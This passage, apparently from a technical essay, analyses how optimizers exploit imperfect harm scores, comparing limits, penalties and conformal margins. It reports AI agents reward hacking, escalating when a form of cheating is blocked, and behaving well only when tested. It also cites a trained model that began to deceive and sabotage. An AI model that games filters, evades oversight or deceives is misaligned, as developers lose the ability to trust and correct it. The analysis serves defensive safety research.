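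The product of $G_A$ and $X$ is large when both are high, and also when both are very negative. In the second case the score overestimates harm, so the filter tends to block the output. The outputs with a large product that remain are mostly ones that serve the agent. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the agent's metric and goal are uncorrelated over all states if $X$ is normally distributed, but positively correlated among the permitted ones. (The zero correlation also requires that $X$ have mean zero and be independent of $G_A$.) In the Gaussian model of the previous section, with an independent, standard normal $G_A$, the correlation rises from 0 among all outputs to 0.56 among accepted outputs.

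This agent has to know the error on each output. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models an agent that needs to know less. In its game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant may then change its own features, at a cost, before being classified. The opening example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

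Contestant's payoff is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so moving from rejection to acceptance gains it 2. Contestant therefore makes the lowest-cost change that would get it accepted, but only if that change costs less than 2. An agent changes nothing if it already passes, or if it is so far from the threshold that passing would cost more than 2.

An agent has different incentives under a limit than when it earns something for each unit by which it lowers the score. Suppose that lowering a reply's harm score by $d$ without reducing its harm costs the agent $20d^2$. With a limit of 0.5 and a prize of 2 for acceptance, the agent lowers the score to exactly 0.5 if it starts less than about 0.32 above the limit, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the agent instead earns 10 per unit of reduction, it lowers every score of at least 0.25 by 0.25, because any further reduction would cost more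 than it earns.

| Original harm score | Final score under a limit of 0.5 | Final score when every reduction earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 (blocked) | 0.65 |

*Calculated for the costs and payoffs in the text.*

In this example, a limit produces less manipulation and leaves most scores unaltered. But it concentrates the manipulation on replies that the filter would otherwise block, so every successful manipulation reverses a decision. The score of the 0.6 reply needs to fall by only 0.1 for the filter to miss it.

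An optimizer can produce much the same result as deliberate evasion without any information about how the classifier works. If the size of a change is measured by the reward it loses, the accepted reply with the highest reward is also the smallest change that gets a blocked reply accepted.

Hardt and colleagues propose a stricter threshold that accounts for the gaming. In the example, if the limit were lowered from 0.5 to about 0.18, only replies with an original score of 0.5 or less could reach it, so the decisions would be the same as if nobody had manipulated anything. However, innocent replies with scores between 0.18 and 0.5 would now have to change to pass. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) makes this objection in general terms, finding that the best solution for the institution puts a high burden on the individuals it classifies.

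The remedy also depends on knowing how much people lose by manipulating each feature. Hardt and colleagues tested it on 7,076 posts, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviews of places. They assumed that spammers lose little by changing features such as word count and more by changing features such as links, since spam without its link earns less. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and they had misjudged these losses. However, they simulated the spammers' responses, so the experiment doesn't show how real spammers would react.

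Hardt and colleagues' efficient algorithm requires costs of a special form, which they call separable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that under such costs, for any two sets of features, changing from one to the other must have zero cost in at least one direction, which seems unrealistic. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best classifier closely is computationally intractable in the worst case. And if an agent can reword a harmful reply at almost no cost, it can meet any threshold, so no choice of threshold helps.

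Real agents are also less exact than Contestant. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that perfectly informed, rational agents would produce sudden jumps in the overall response to a decision rule, and that such jumps are often missing from real data. Manipulated scores are therefore likely to be spread over a range near the limit, with some agents overshooting and others failing.

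Some changes made to pass a limit are improvements rather than gaming. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes the two by the causal structure behind the features. A developer wants an assistant to lower a reply's score from 0.6 to 0.5 by dropping a dangerous suggestion, not by changing the tone. Both changes satisfy the limit equally well, so the developer has to choose features that are hard to change without changing the harm.

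### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion in his argument about patches, without assuming a published rule or a rival player. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a reference site that covers AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. When the programmers penalize heroin, it switches to cocaine, and when they ban every listed drug, it plans research on an unlisted one. Each patch leaves the original reason for the plan in place, so the next-best plan is usually the one most like the plan just blocked.

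The argument depends on three conditions. The system must be searching, so that whatever made the blocked option attractive also favours similar options. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all those options, unlike noughts and crosses, where a programmer can ban the centre square and check every other square for a substitute. The programmers must also lack an exact definition of what they value, because otherwise they could forbid everything bad.

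Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that maximizing something and then ruling out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty "looks totally doomed". He therefore doubted that anyone would build such a system, and read the argument as a case against the whole design. But a harm filter on an assistant trained for high ratings is fairly similar to that design. The main difference is that a trained classifier covers far more cases than a handwritten penalty.

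Digital evolution is a fair test of the argument because evolutionary search has no understanding of the limits it faces. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects researchers' accounts of such experiments. In one, the program GenProg evolved repairs to faulty software under a cap on processor use, meant to prevent runaway computation. Some of the evolved programs slept forever, so they never finished, but they stayed within the cap because sleeping uses no processor time.

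Another case is even closer to a harm limit. The researcher Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop copying when they received them. When he made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, the programs evolved to perform speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance.

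Ofria eventually succeeded when he stopped relying on a proxy in a separate test and instead tracked copying rates in the live population, removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. In the GenProg experiments, too, changes to the tests and bans on particular behaviours eventually produced working repairs. But some physicists searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon gave up. Their search first put every atom at the same point, and after they patched the model, it produced a result that broke another physical law. The successes show that patching can eventually work, but the collection picks out surprising cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often patching fails.

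The argument also assumes that the harm score misses some harmful outputs. *Steering RL Training* compared several ways of stopping a model from exploiting its reward during training. With a monitor that made no errors, penalizing the flagged samples or leaving them out of training stopped the exploit, and the model performed at least as well as one trained where the exploit didn't exist. So blocking an exploit doesn't push a search toward similar ones if those are blocked too, though few developers have an error-free monitor.

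The behavior of recent AI agents further supports the argument. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents often escalate when developers block one way of cheating on a test. For example, when one team blocked certain actions on a code-hosting site, its agents tried to get round the block with other commands. The survey gathers incidents and evaluations from many sources, so it is good evidence that this happens but gives no overall rate.

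A developer could have the system learn what its patches have in common, instead of adding new ones forever. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and she forbids that too. A robot that treated these prohibitions as examples of a more general rule might learn not to break any vases, and perhaps not to break other things.

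A harm classifier already does more or less this. Its labelled examples are the patches, and its score is the general rule it infers from them. The inference works best when the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits the examples. For instance, "vases" is easier to learn than a list of colours. But if a person gives the reward by pressing a button, the simplest rule may be to get the button pressed, and more examples of the same kind won't correct that.

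The inference also has the same weakness as the classifier in the earlier example. If every patch comes from replies with $x_2$ near zero, the patches contain almost no information about large values of $x_2$. Rogero describes an experiment at Anthropic that fits this pattern. A model that had learned to exploit its rewards also began to deceive and sabotage, and further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. So learning from patches should greatly reduce the number of misses, but the remaining ones will tend to lie far from the patches, and a strong search for reward may well find them.

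Arbital suggests reversing the default, so that the system may use only strategies in conservative, approved categories. In the example, the filter would accept a reply only if its score were at most 0.5 and its $x_2$ were within the training range, so true harm could never exceed 0.54. But the filter would also block every harmless reply that was unusual. With real text, somebody also has to build a measure of "unusual", which is another imperfect score that the optimizer can exploit.

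### Blind search and an agent that models the classifier

Some of Ofria's mutant programs happened to stop copying themselves when they met the test inputs, so the filter spared them and their descendants took over. They appeared to be playing dead for an examiner, though they had no awareness of being tested. An agent that understood the filter could behave the same way, so an evasive-looking output is weak evidence about what produced it.

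Language models seem to find exploits both by chance and deliberately. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models came across some exploits by chance, received a reward, and then used them more and more. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Such a rationale suggests that the model didn't take the shortcut by luck alone, though it isn't necessarily a plan to fool a classifier.

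The difference affects what a developer should do. A blind search finds misses by trying many outputs, so comparing fewer candidates directly reduces the risk. Testing it is also informative if the test uses the same inputs and selection pressure as real use. The developer can also label the outputs the search selects, find the misses, and retrain the classifier on them.

An agent with a good model of the classifier can do its trial and error internally, so limiting its attempts achieves less. If it can tell a test from real use, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of good behaviour in use. Retraining on the cases the developer catches may also leave the agent with subtler forms of manipulation. Hiding the classifier's details should help for a while, but Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy isn't robust, because details leak and outsiders can often infer them from the classifier's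 decisions. The more durable defences are to base the score on features that are hard to fake, to add checks the agent can't observe, and to change the training that gave it a reason to evade the filter.

A developer can sometimes tell a blind search from an agent that uses a model of the filter by changing the filter. A blind search has to discover the change through new failures, so it adapts only after many trials. An agent that adapts after reading a description of the new filter, before it gets any feedback, is using a model of the filter.

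## Theory: a limit, a penalty and a maximized score compared

An imperfect harm score can fail as a limit because of noise, unfamiliar outputs or deliberate evasion. These failures alone don't count against limits, because a developer who subtracts the same score from the reward, or simply minimizes it, relies on the same imperfect score. A standard mathematical technique turns a limit into a penalty. If the conversion were always exact, both methods would lead to the same outputs, and a limit would be exactly as exploitable as a penalty.

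### Turning a limit into a penalty

The problem is to maximize the reward $R(y)$ while the harm score $S(y)$ stays at or below the limit $L$. The Lagrangian method puts both parts into one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(y,\lambda) = R(y) - \lambda\,\bigl(S(y) - L\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Suppose one person picks the reply $y$ to maximize this expression, and a second person then picks $\lambda$ to minimize it. If the reply scores above the limit, the second person can raise $\lambda$ without bound, which drives the expression towards minus infinity. If the reply scores below the limit, a positive $\lambda$ would increase the expression, so the second person sets $\lambda$ to zero and the expression equals the reward. The first person should therefore pick the highest-reward reply within the limit, which is the original problem.

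Now suppose the second person goes first. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, the term $\lambda L$ is the same for every reply, so the first person maximizes $R(y) - \lambda S(y)$, which penalizes the score with weight $\lambda$. If the limit doesn't bind, the right weight is zero, and the score doesn't affect the choice.

Choosing $\lambda$ before the reply, instead of after it, can raise the best value but never lower it. The difference is called the duality gap. If the gap is zero, some weight makes the reply chosen under the limit one of the best replies under the penalty. Otherwise, there may be no such weight.

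The gap is zero when the problem is convex, which here means roughly that each increase in the allowed score adds less reward than the one before. For example, suppose the best reward available at score $x$ is $2\sqrt{x}$. With a limit of 0.25, the optimizer picks $x = 0.25$. With a penalty weight of 2, it maximizes $2\sqrt{x} - 2x$ and picks the same point.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a problem without this property. The optimizer maximizes a reward of $-\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, and the harm score is $\sin x$. Under a limit of 0.5 on the score, it picks $x = \pi/6$, where the score is 0.5. With a penalty instead, any weight below 1 leads to the maximum score of 1 and any weight above 1 leads to a score of 0, so no fixed weight gives a score in between.

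### Five replies

The same thing happens when an assistant chooses among a few drafts. The table lists five hypothetical replies and the settings under which an optimizer would return each one.

| Reply | Reward | Harm score | True harm | Chosen under a limit of | Chosen under a penalty weight of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.45 | never |
| B | 5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 to 0.48 | never |
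| C | 7 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.48 to 0.80 | 6.25 to 12.77 |
| D | 9 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 or more | 0 to 6.25 |
| E | 1 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 12.77 or more |

*At a limit shared by two rows, the optimizer takes the higher-reward reply. At a shared weight, the two replies tie.*

With either a limit of 0.5 or a penalty weight of 10, the optimizer returns C, a popular reply whose harm the classifier badly underestimates. Tightening the limit to 0.3 changes the result to A, which is nearly harmless, while doubling the weight to 20 changes it to E, which has a true harm of 0.60 despite having the lowest score. Minimizing the score also leads to E, which might be an oddly worded refusal that fails to help a user in trouble.

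No penalty weight selects A or B. A penalty can select only points on the outer edge of a graph of reward against score, and A lies just below the straight line from E to C. If A's reward were 2.2 instead of 2, weights between about 12.6 and 13.3 would select it. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a developer can't know whether the desired point is on the edge without first solving the limit problem.

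The developer could avoid this problem by penalizing only the part of the score above the limit. With a limit of 0.3 and any weight above about 28, the optimizer would then return A, and it would gain nothing by choosing a reply with an even lower score. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism.

The example shows that the same classifier error can affect a limit and a penalty differently. Minimizing the score leads to E, which has the largest underestimate (0.59). The limit of 0.5 leads to C, which has a smaller underestimate (0.42) but a high reward and more actual harm. Because the true-harm column is invented, the example can't show that limits are generally safer. If A had a true harm of 0.95, tightening the limit would have been the worse reaction.

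### Limits on each reply and limits on the average

So far the limit has applied to each reply. Much work on training language models instead limits the average score over many replies, which changes the comparison.

A limit on the average score lets the assistant mix replies that score above the limit with replies that score below it. If the average must be at or below 0.3, the mix with the most reward returns C about 62% of the time and E the rest. Its average reward is 4.70, compared with 2 for A, but its average true harm is about 0.79, compared with 0.10 for A. If people counted any reply with true harm above 0.5 as harmful, both C and E would be harmful.

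Mixing also makes a limit and a penalty equivalent. With a limit of 0.3 on each reply, the duality gap is 2.70, the difference between A's reward and the 4.70 that the mix earns. With a limit on the average, the gap is zero. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove this for reinforcement learning in general, provided that rewards and scores are bounded, policies (rules for choosing actions) may be random, and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare. Their proof uses the fact that if one policy meets a strict limit and another meets a loose one, a random policy can achieve any weighted average of their rewards and the same weighted average of their scores. The trade-off curve therefore can't have a dent like the one around A.

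Even with a zero gap, finding the right weight may not give a developer the right policy. At a weight of 12.77, C and E tie, so every mix of them ties too, and the penalty doesn't single out the right mix, which returns C 62% of the time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. With most weights, the robot's best policy breaks at least one requirement, and with the one correct pair of weights, all policies are equally good.

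Training methods often adjust the weight, raising it when the average score is over the limit and lowering it when the score is under. In the robot example, this makes the policy switch back and forth. The requirements hold on average over time, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues warn that the policy at the step where training stops can't be assumed to be close to optimal. In the example with five replies, a developer who stopped at the wrong moment could deploy an assistant that always returns C.

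Language models are less prone to this problem because the usual objective also penalizes moving away from a reference model, which makes the best policy unique for each harm penalty weight. If the reference model returns the five replies equally often and the reference penalty has weight 1, a harm penalty weight of about 11.7 brings the average score to 0.3. The assistant then returns C 39% of the time, E 24%, A 23%, and B or D the remaining 14%. Average true harm is about 0.6, still far above the 0.10 under the limit on each reply.

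The equivalence can also fail for average limits if the developer isn't sure how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) works through a small problem in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range, and the policy must satisfy the limit in the worst case. The duality gap is positive in this problem and closes when the range shrinks to a single value.

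Some training methods limit the average harm cost, even though this can work much worse than limiting the cost of each response. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains a language model for helpfulness under a learned harm cost, started with a requirement on every response but switched to the average because safety is hard to guarantee for all possible responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also limits the average, and argues that enforcing the limit on every sample would make training brittle, because the single worst violation would drive it. These are reasonable points about training, but they apply less to a filter on finished drafts, like the advice assistant's, which can check each draft separately.

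When a limit applies to the average harm score, very low scores on safe responses can make up for high scores on unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". The model it starts from already had an average score under the threshold, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training aimed at each response instead of the average reduced the number of unsafe responses, though the paper says that finding a model that is safe on every response is extremely hard, if not impossible. Other methods fall between limiting the average and limiting each response. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one successor to Safe RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee and another constrains the distribution of scores instead of their average.

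Letting low scores offset high ones also restores the incentive that a limit was supposed to remove. Under a binding average limit, lowering one reply's score from 0.4 to 0.1 lets other replies' scores rise by a total of 0.3. If scores can be negative and the average limit is 0, one reply with a score of −10 offsets twenty replies with scores of 0.5. Training then favors whatever text gets an absurdly low score, as it would under a penalty. When the weight on the harm score is positive, each training step is a step on a penalized objective.

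Ramirez and colleagues nevertheless make a good practical case for limits. In one classification task, they required an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed penalty weights they tried hit the target, though they note that a finer search might find one that does. An adjustable weight hit it for 15 of 20 step sizes. They also argue that a stated limit makes a developer accountable, because relaxing it is a visible decision, while lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. But these arguments concern control of the measured score. They also acknowledge that a penalty may work better for a proxy with no clear threshold, which describes many harm scores.

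### Minimizing the score

The simplest way to exploit a score is to drive it as low as possible. In the Gaussian model, the score is true harm plus independent noise of the same size. Among 1,000 outputs, the lowest score averages about −4.6. That output's expected harm is half that, about −2.3, so the score greatly overstates how safe the output is. Even so, the probability that it is harmful is only a few in a million, compared with 15.9% for a random output.

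Majka and El-Mhamdi would call this a benign Goodhart effect. The correlation between the proxy and the goal weakens among the most extreme cases, but the goal keeps improving, so a score with Gaussian errors is quite safe to minimize if harm is the only concern. However, with $\rho = 0.5$, minimizing the score selects an output whose reward is more than one standard deviation below average.

Searching through more outputs can make the result worse if very large errors are more common. Suppose a bug gives one output in 10,000 a score of −20, whatever its true harm. The lowest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average harm of −1.8, and the lowest of 1,000 improves slightly to −2.1. With 10,000 outputs the average rises to −1.0. With 100,000 it returns to 0, no better than without searching, because the lowest-scoring output is almost always one that triggered the bug.

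Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is an independent error, and ask what happens to $V$ among outputs with $U$ above a threshold $t$. In the notation used here, $U$ is the harm score with its sign reversed and $V$ is safety. If $X$ has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors become rare only slowly, and $V$ has a sufficiently lighter one, then

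$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

An extremely good proxy value could come from extreme safety or from an extreme error, and with these tails the error is much more likely. If the error's tail is light enough and safety has no upper bound, the expected value of $V$ instead grows without limit.

That reassuring half of the result depends on the proxy's errors being independent of $V$. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, $V$ is standard normal, and the proxy has normally distributed errors when $V$ is between −1 and 1 but is exact otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every value of $V$. Yet the expected value of $V$ among the highest-scoring outputs levels off at about 1 instead of growing without limit, because most of those outputs have $V$ no higher than 1 and a large positive error.

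El-Mhamdi and Hoang find still worse cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If the goal is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the error follows a heavy-tailed power law, selecting harder first raises the goal and then lowers it. They derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. By this rule, a proxy that has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal can safely be used to select the top 49% of candidates, but selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. They also construct a case in which the worst outputs have the heaviest-tailed errors. In that case, selecting harder eventually makes the goal worse without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal.

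Kwa and colleagues found that the language reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so the risk these theorems describe may be uncommon in practice. A score between 0 and 1 also can't have unbounded errors, although a score that jumps to 0 on some strange text has much the same effect as one with unbounded errors.

### Which of these failures a limit avoids

A moderate limit on each output avoids the failures that come from selecting extreme scores. If the limit accepts a fraction $q$ of outputs, any kind of output can be at most $1/q$ times as common among accepted outputs as it was before. With $q = 0.5$, the harmful share is at most double the original, however heavy the tails and however the errors depend on harm. The bound weakens as the limit becomes stricter. In the bug example, a limit of 0 accepts half of all outputs, and about one in 5,000 of those triggered the bug. With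 a limit of −10, nearly all accepted outputs triggered it. Kwa and colleagues' theorem is about a threshold, and they note that it could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. A sufficiently strict limit therefore fails in the same way as minimization.

A limit on the average harm score does not give this protection. Kwa and colleagues show that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model, by producing extreme outputs very rarely. A policy can lower an average harm score in the same way. If one reply in a thousand scores −1,000, the average falls by about 1 while nearly all the other replies stay the same.

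The bound of $1/q$ also covers only the selection done by the limit. When an optimizer returns the highest-reward output of 1,000, it can make some kinds of output up to 1,000 times as common as they would otherwise be, and the limit does not prevent this. A limit should therefore be compared with a penalty that achieves the same reward with the same number of candidates. The next table makes this comparison in the Gaussian model with $\rho = 0.5$ and 1,000 candidates, of which the limit accepts only some.

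| Average reward | Limit | Harmful under the limit | Penalty weight | Harmful under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 1 | 43% | 0.32 | 36% |
| 2.6 | 0 | 22% | 0.43 | 22% |
| 2.2 | −1 | 6% | 0.58 | 11% |

*Calculated from the model. Each row pairs a limit with the penalty weight that yields the same average reward.*

The penalty is safer when the limit is loose, the limit is safer when it is strict, and the two are equally safe in the middle row. The penalty has the lower average harm in all three rows (0.23 against 0.45 in the middle row), but it lets a high reward offset a high harm score, so the scores of the chosen outputs vary more. In the middle row, about a fifth of the outputs chosen under the penalty would have failed the limit.

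This result depends on well-behaved errors. If the score has the bug described above, the penalty in the middle row gives each affected output a bonus of about 8.6, which no ordinary output can match. The optimizer then picks an affected output about 10% of the time when choosing among 1,000 candidates and 63% of the time among 10,000. Under the limit of 0, which gives no such bonus, it picks one less than 0.1% of the time for either number of candidates. How dangerous this is depends on what the affected outputs contain.

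*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of Goodhart effects. It represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and every reward is a direction in that space. An optimizer that follows an imperfect reward usually increases the true reward at first. When it reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In the paper's simulations, which used a wide range of small environments, the true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of cases.

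They don't study harm limits, but an average harm limit adds one more face. Along that face the score stays constant, so the optimizer moves in whatever direction raises the reward without raising the score. True harm rises if that direction also leads towards outputs whose harm the score underestimates. This is the geometric form of the earlier condition that reward still predicts harm once the score is known.

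Theory alone therefore supports a fairly narrow claim for limits. A moderate limit on each output protects against rare, enormous errors in the harm score because it removes the incentive to seek extreme scores. Maximizing the reward still pushes towards harmful outputs that the score misses. When errors are small and well behaved, this can make a limit as risky as a penalty with the same reward, or riskier.

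## Engineering simulations: optimizing under a learned constraint

Theory alone can't settle how large these effects are when an optimizer works against a score learned from data. Engineering design is the cleanest place to measure them. An engineer looking for the cheapest chemical reactor that still makes enough product may have a simulator that gives the output of any design but is too slow to use inside an optimizer. So she simulates about a thousand designs, trains a fast model on the results, and has the optimizer find the cheapest design that the fast model predicts will make enough. She can then simulate that one design to check whether it really does.

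The fast model, called a surrogate, corresponds to the harm score, and true harm corresponds to how far a design falls short in the simulator. In these studies the simulator defines the truth, and the optimizer cannot consult it while searching. With a chat assistant, deciding whether an accepted reply is harmful takes another imperfect judge, such as a human labeller or a second classifier.

Engineers already know that surrogates fail under optimization. *HFORD* (2026), a paper on designing tiny coils for millimetre-wave chips, calls the problem an "optimization illusion". The surrogate predicts that the optimized coil meets its target almost exactly, but the full electromagnetic simulation shows a large miss, even if the surrogate was accurate on held-out designs. The surrogate supplies the objective in that case, and *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents search for better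 aircraft wings, makes the same point about limits. A search favours a design whose failure the surrogate misses, because that failure doesn't count against it.

### A safety margin from held-out data

Split conformal prediction is a standard way to turn a model's past errors into a safety margin. A design $x$ is acceptable if its true constraint value $h(x)$ is at most 0, and the surrogate estimates that value as $\hat h(x)$. The engineer sets aside some simulated designs that were not used in training and computes the error $h - \hat h$ for each, which is positive when the surrogate underestimates $h$. With 99 such designs, she sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest as the margin $\hat q$. The optimizer must then satisfy $\hat h(x) + \hat q \le 0$ instead of $\hat h(x) \le 0$.

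One more random design brings the total to 100 errors from the same source, so, barring ties, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors. When that happens, the true value is at most $\hat h(x) + \hat q$, and the margin is said to cover the design. This argument holds whatever the quality of the surrogate, but a bad surrogate gets a large margin.

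The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the 100 errors would be just as probable in any other order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. An optimizer's design is not exchangeable with random designs, because the optimizer picked it for its low cost, using a rule that includes both the surrogate and the margin.

### Three simulated systems

In their preprint, Thind and colleagues measured how much this matters on three systems. The methane reactor has five design variables (two gas flows, the temperature, and the tube's diameter and length) and must produce a minimum flow of benzene. The Williams–Otto plant, a chemical process that engineers have used as a test problem since 1960, also has five and must reach a minimum product flow. In the Hanoi water network, the optimizer chooses eight pipe diameters, and the pressure must stay above a minimum at all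 31 junctions. The team did five runs on each system, with 200 different cost functions in each run.

| | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto plant | Hanoi network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned designs that break the true constraint, no margin | 48.8% | 36.6% | 50.7% |
| The same, with a 90% conformal margin | 48.5% | 35.2% | 48.5% |
| Random designs the margin covers | 89–94% | 90–92% | 90–92% |

*The first two rows are averages over five runs. The last row gives the range across runs.*

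The first two rows estimate the selected risk. The margin worked as intended for random designs but had almost no effect on the returned ones. In 6 of the 15 runs, violations rose slightly.

Training made the surrogates overestimate the constraint value at most of the training designs, so they were already conservative there. The margin therefore had little left to correct, and in two runs it was slightly negative, which loosened the limit. This makes the high violation rates more striking, since a generally optimistic surrogate can't explain them. However, violation rates of a third to a half are not a fair estimate for ordinary cost functions. Outside one separate diagnostic experiment, the cost functions came from five families, and two of these deliberately steered the solver towards designs where the surrogate was known to be too optimistic.

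The diagnostic experiment is better evidence on that point, because its costs were random and not chosen to exploit the surrogate's errors. It tested six combinations of system, surrogate and margin type five times each, using the methane reactor and the Williams–Otto plant. The margins covered between 89.5% and 99% of random designs, but coverage of the returned designs fell below 90% in 26 of the 30 runs. The worst run produced the 17% mentioned earlier.

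### Closeness to the limit or the optimizer's choice

Returned designs cluster at the limit, as the Gaussian model predicted. The surrogate might be less accurate there, in which case the optimizer's choice among designs at the limit would be irrelevant. To test this, Thind and colleagues drew designs at random for comparison and kept those whose scores, with the margin added, were about as close to the limit as the scores of the returned designs.

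On the Williams–Otto plant, the margin covered at least 99% of these matched designs, but its coverage of the returned designs was 12 to 46 percentage points lower. On the methane reactor, coverage of the matched designs was mostly between 80% and 99%, and coverage of the returned designs was still 20 to 70 points lower in most runs. So closeness to the limit explains only a small part of the loss, and most of it comes from which designs near the limit the optimizer picks. The exception was one combination on the methane reactor, whose margin covered at least 94% of the returned designs in four of five repetitions. In three repetitions of that combination, the search found no matched designs for comparison.

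A second test added a penalty to the cost function that pulled the solver towards a fixed design that comfortably met the constraint. As the weight on this penalty rose from 0 to 1,000, coverage of the returned designs rose and reached 100% in 28 of 30 runs. This is weaker evidence than the matched comparison, because a strong enough penalty moves every returned design close to the same safe point, where good coverage is expected.

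In the Gaussian model, selection was dangerous only if the reward still predicted harm once the score was known. A binding engineering constraint probably creates that relation by itself, which would explain why random cost functions, with no built-in preference for violations, still lead the solver to the surrogate's mistakes. Where the surrogate accepts designs that violate the true constraint, the accepted region bulges out past the true one. A solver that minimizes cost picks the accepted design farthest in the direction of decreasing cost, and the bulges extend farthest. Low cost and hidden violation therefore go together along the learned boundary.

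These mistakes can be too rare for ordinary tests to detect. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated, its data come from random assignment, and separate data are used for the final evaluation. The optimized decision still looks about as good as the best possible one but achieves nothing. The optimizer has exploited errors in a region with few data points, where they hardly affect the model's average accuracy. This example concerns an objective, but a surrogate constraint can have the same kind of sparse region.

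### Why more coverage or reweighting doesn't fix it

In the unit-square proof described earlier, where the true constraint is $u + v \le 1$ and the surrogate checks only $v$, raising the coverage from 90% to 99% left the selected risk unchanged but made each violation smaller. With a 90% margin, the solver stops at about $v = 0.1$, so the sum is about 1.1 whenever it picks $u = 1$. With a 99% margin, it stops at about $v = 0.01$ and the sum is about 1.01. The larger margin helps if small violations are harmless, but not if any violation counts, and it leaves the surrogate accepting only 1% of the square.

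The selected risk can still take any value from 0 to 1 when the surrogate's errors average zero. To show this, Thind and colleagues replace the surrogate in this example, which never overestimates the true constraint value, with the best-fitting surrogate that uses only $v$. The new surrogate in effect replaces $u$ with its average of ½.

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) reweights the calibration data to adapt the method to a protein engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to propose better ones. The training data influence which proteins the engineer tries next, but the relation between a protein and its properties stays the same. The paper calls this feedback covariate shift. Roughly speaking, if the design algorithm is five times as likely to propose a certain protein as the original sampling was, that protein's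 error gets five times the weight in setting the margin. With the correct weights, the coverage guarantee holds again.

This method fails when the limit binds, because a random design has zero probability of landing exactly on the learned boundary. Proving this requires ruling out a boundary with positive probability. The boundaries for different margins don't overlap, so at most countably many margins can have such a boundary, and a margin computed from continuously distributed errors has zero probability of being one of them.

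The guarantee can fail even when the limit doesn't bind every time. In Thind and colleagues' certification study, the limit was binding for 64% of the returned designs on the methane reactor and 70% on the Williams–Otto plant.

### Conformal constraint learning

Several remedies exist, all with some loss in the objective. One is to vary the margin with the surrogate's local uncertainty. In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) train a second model to predict the size of the surrogate's error at each design. They use the predicted error to build an interval around the surrogate's prediction and accept a design only if the whole interval lies in the allowed range. On the methane reactor, with 100 random cost functions and a target of 90%, the returned designs met the true constraint at the target rate for all four kinds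 of surrogate. Without the intervals, no surrogate reached the target. With them, the objective value was on average about 7% worse than with methods that combine many surrogates.

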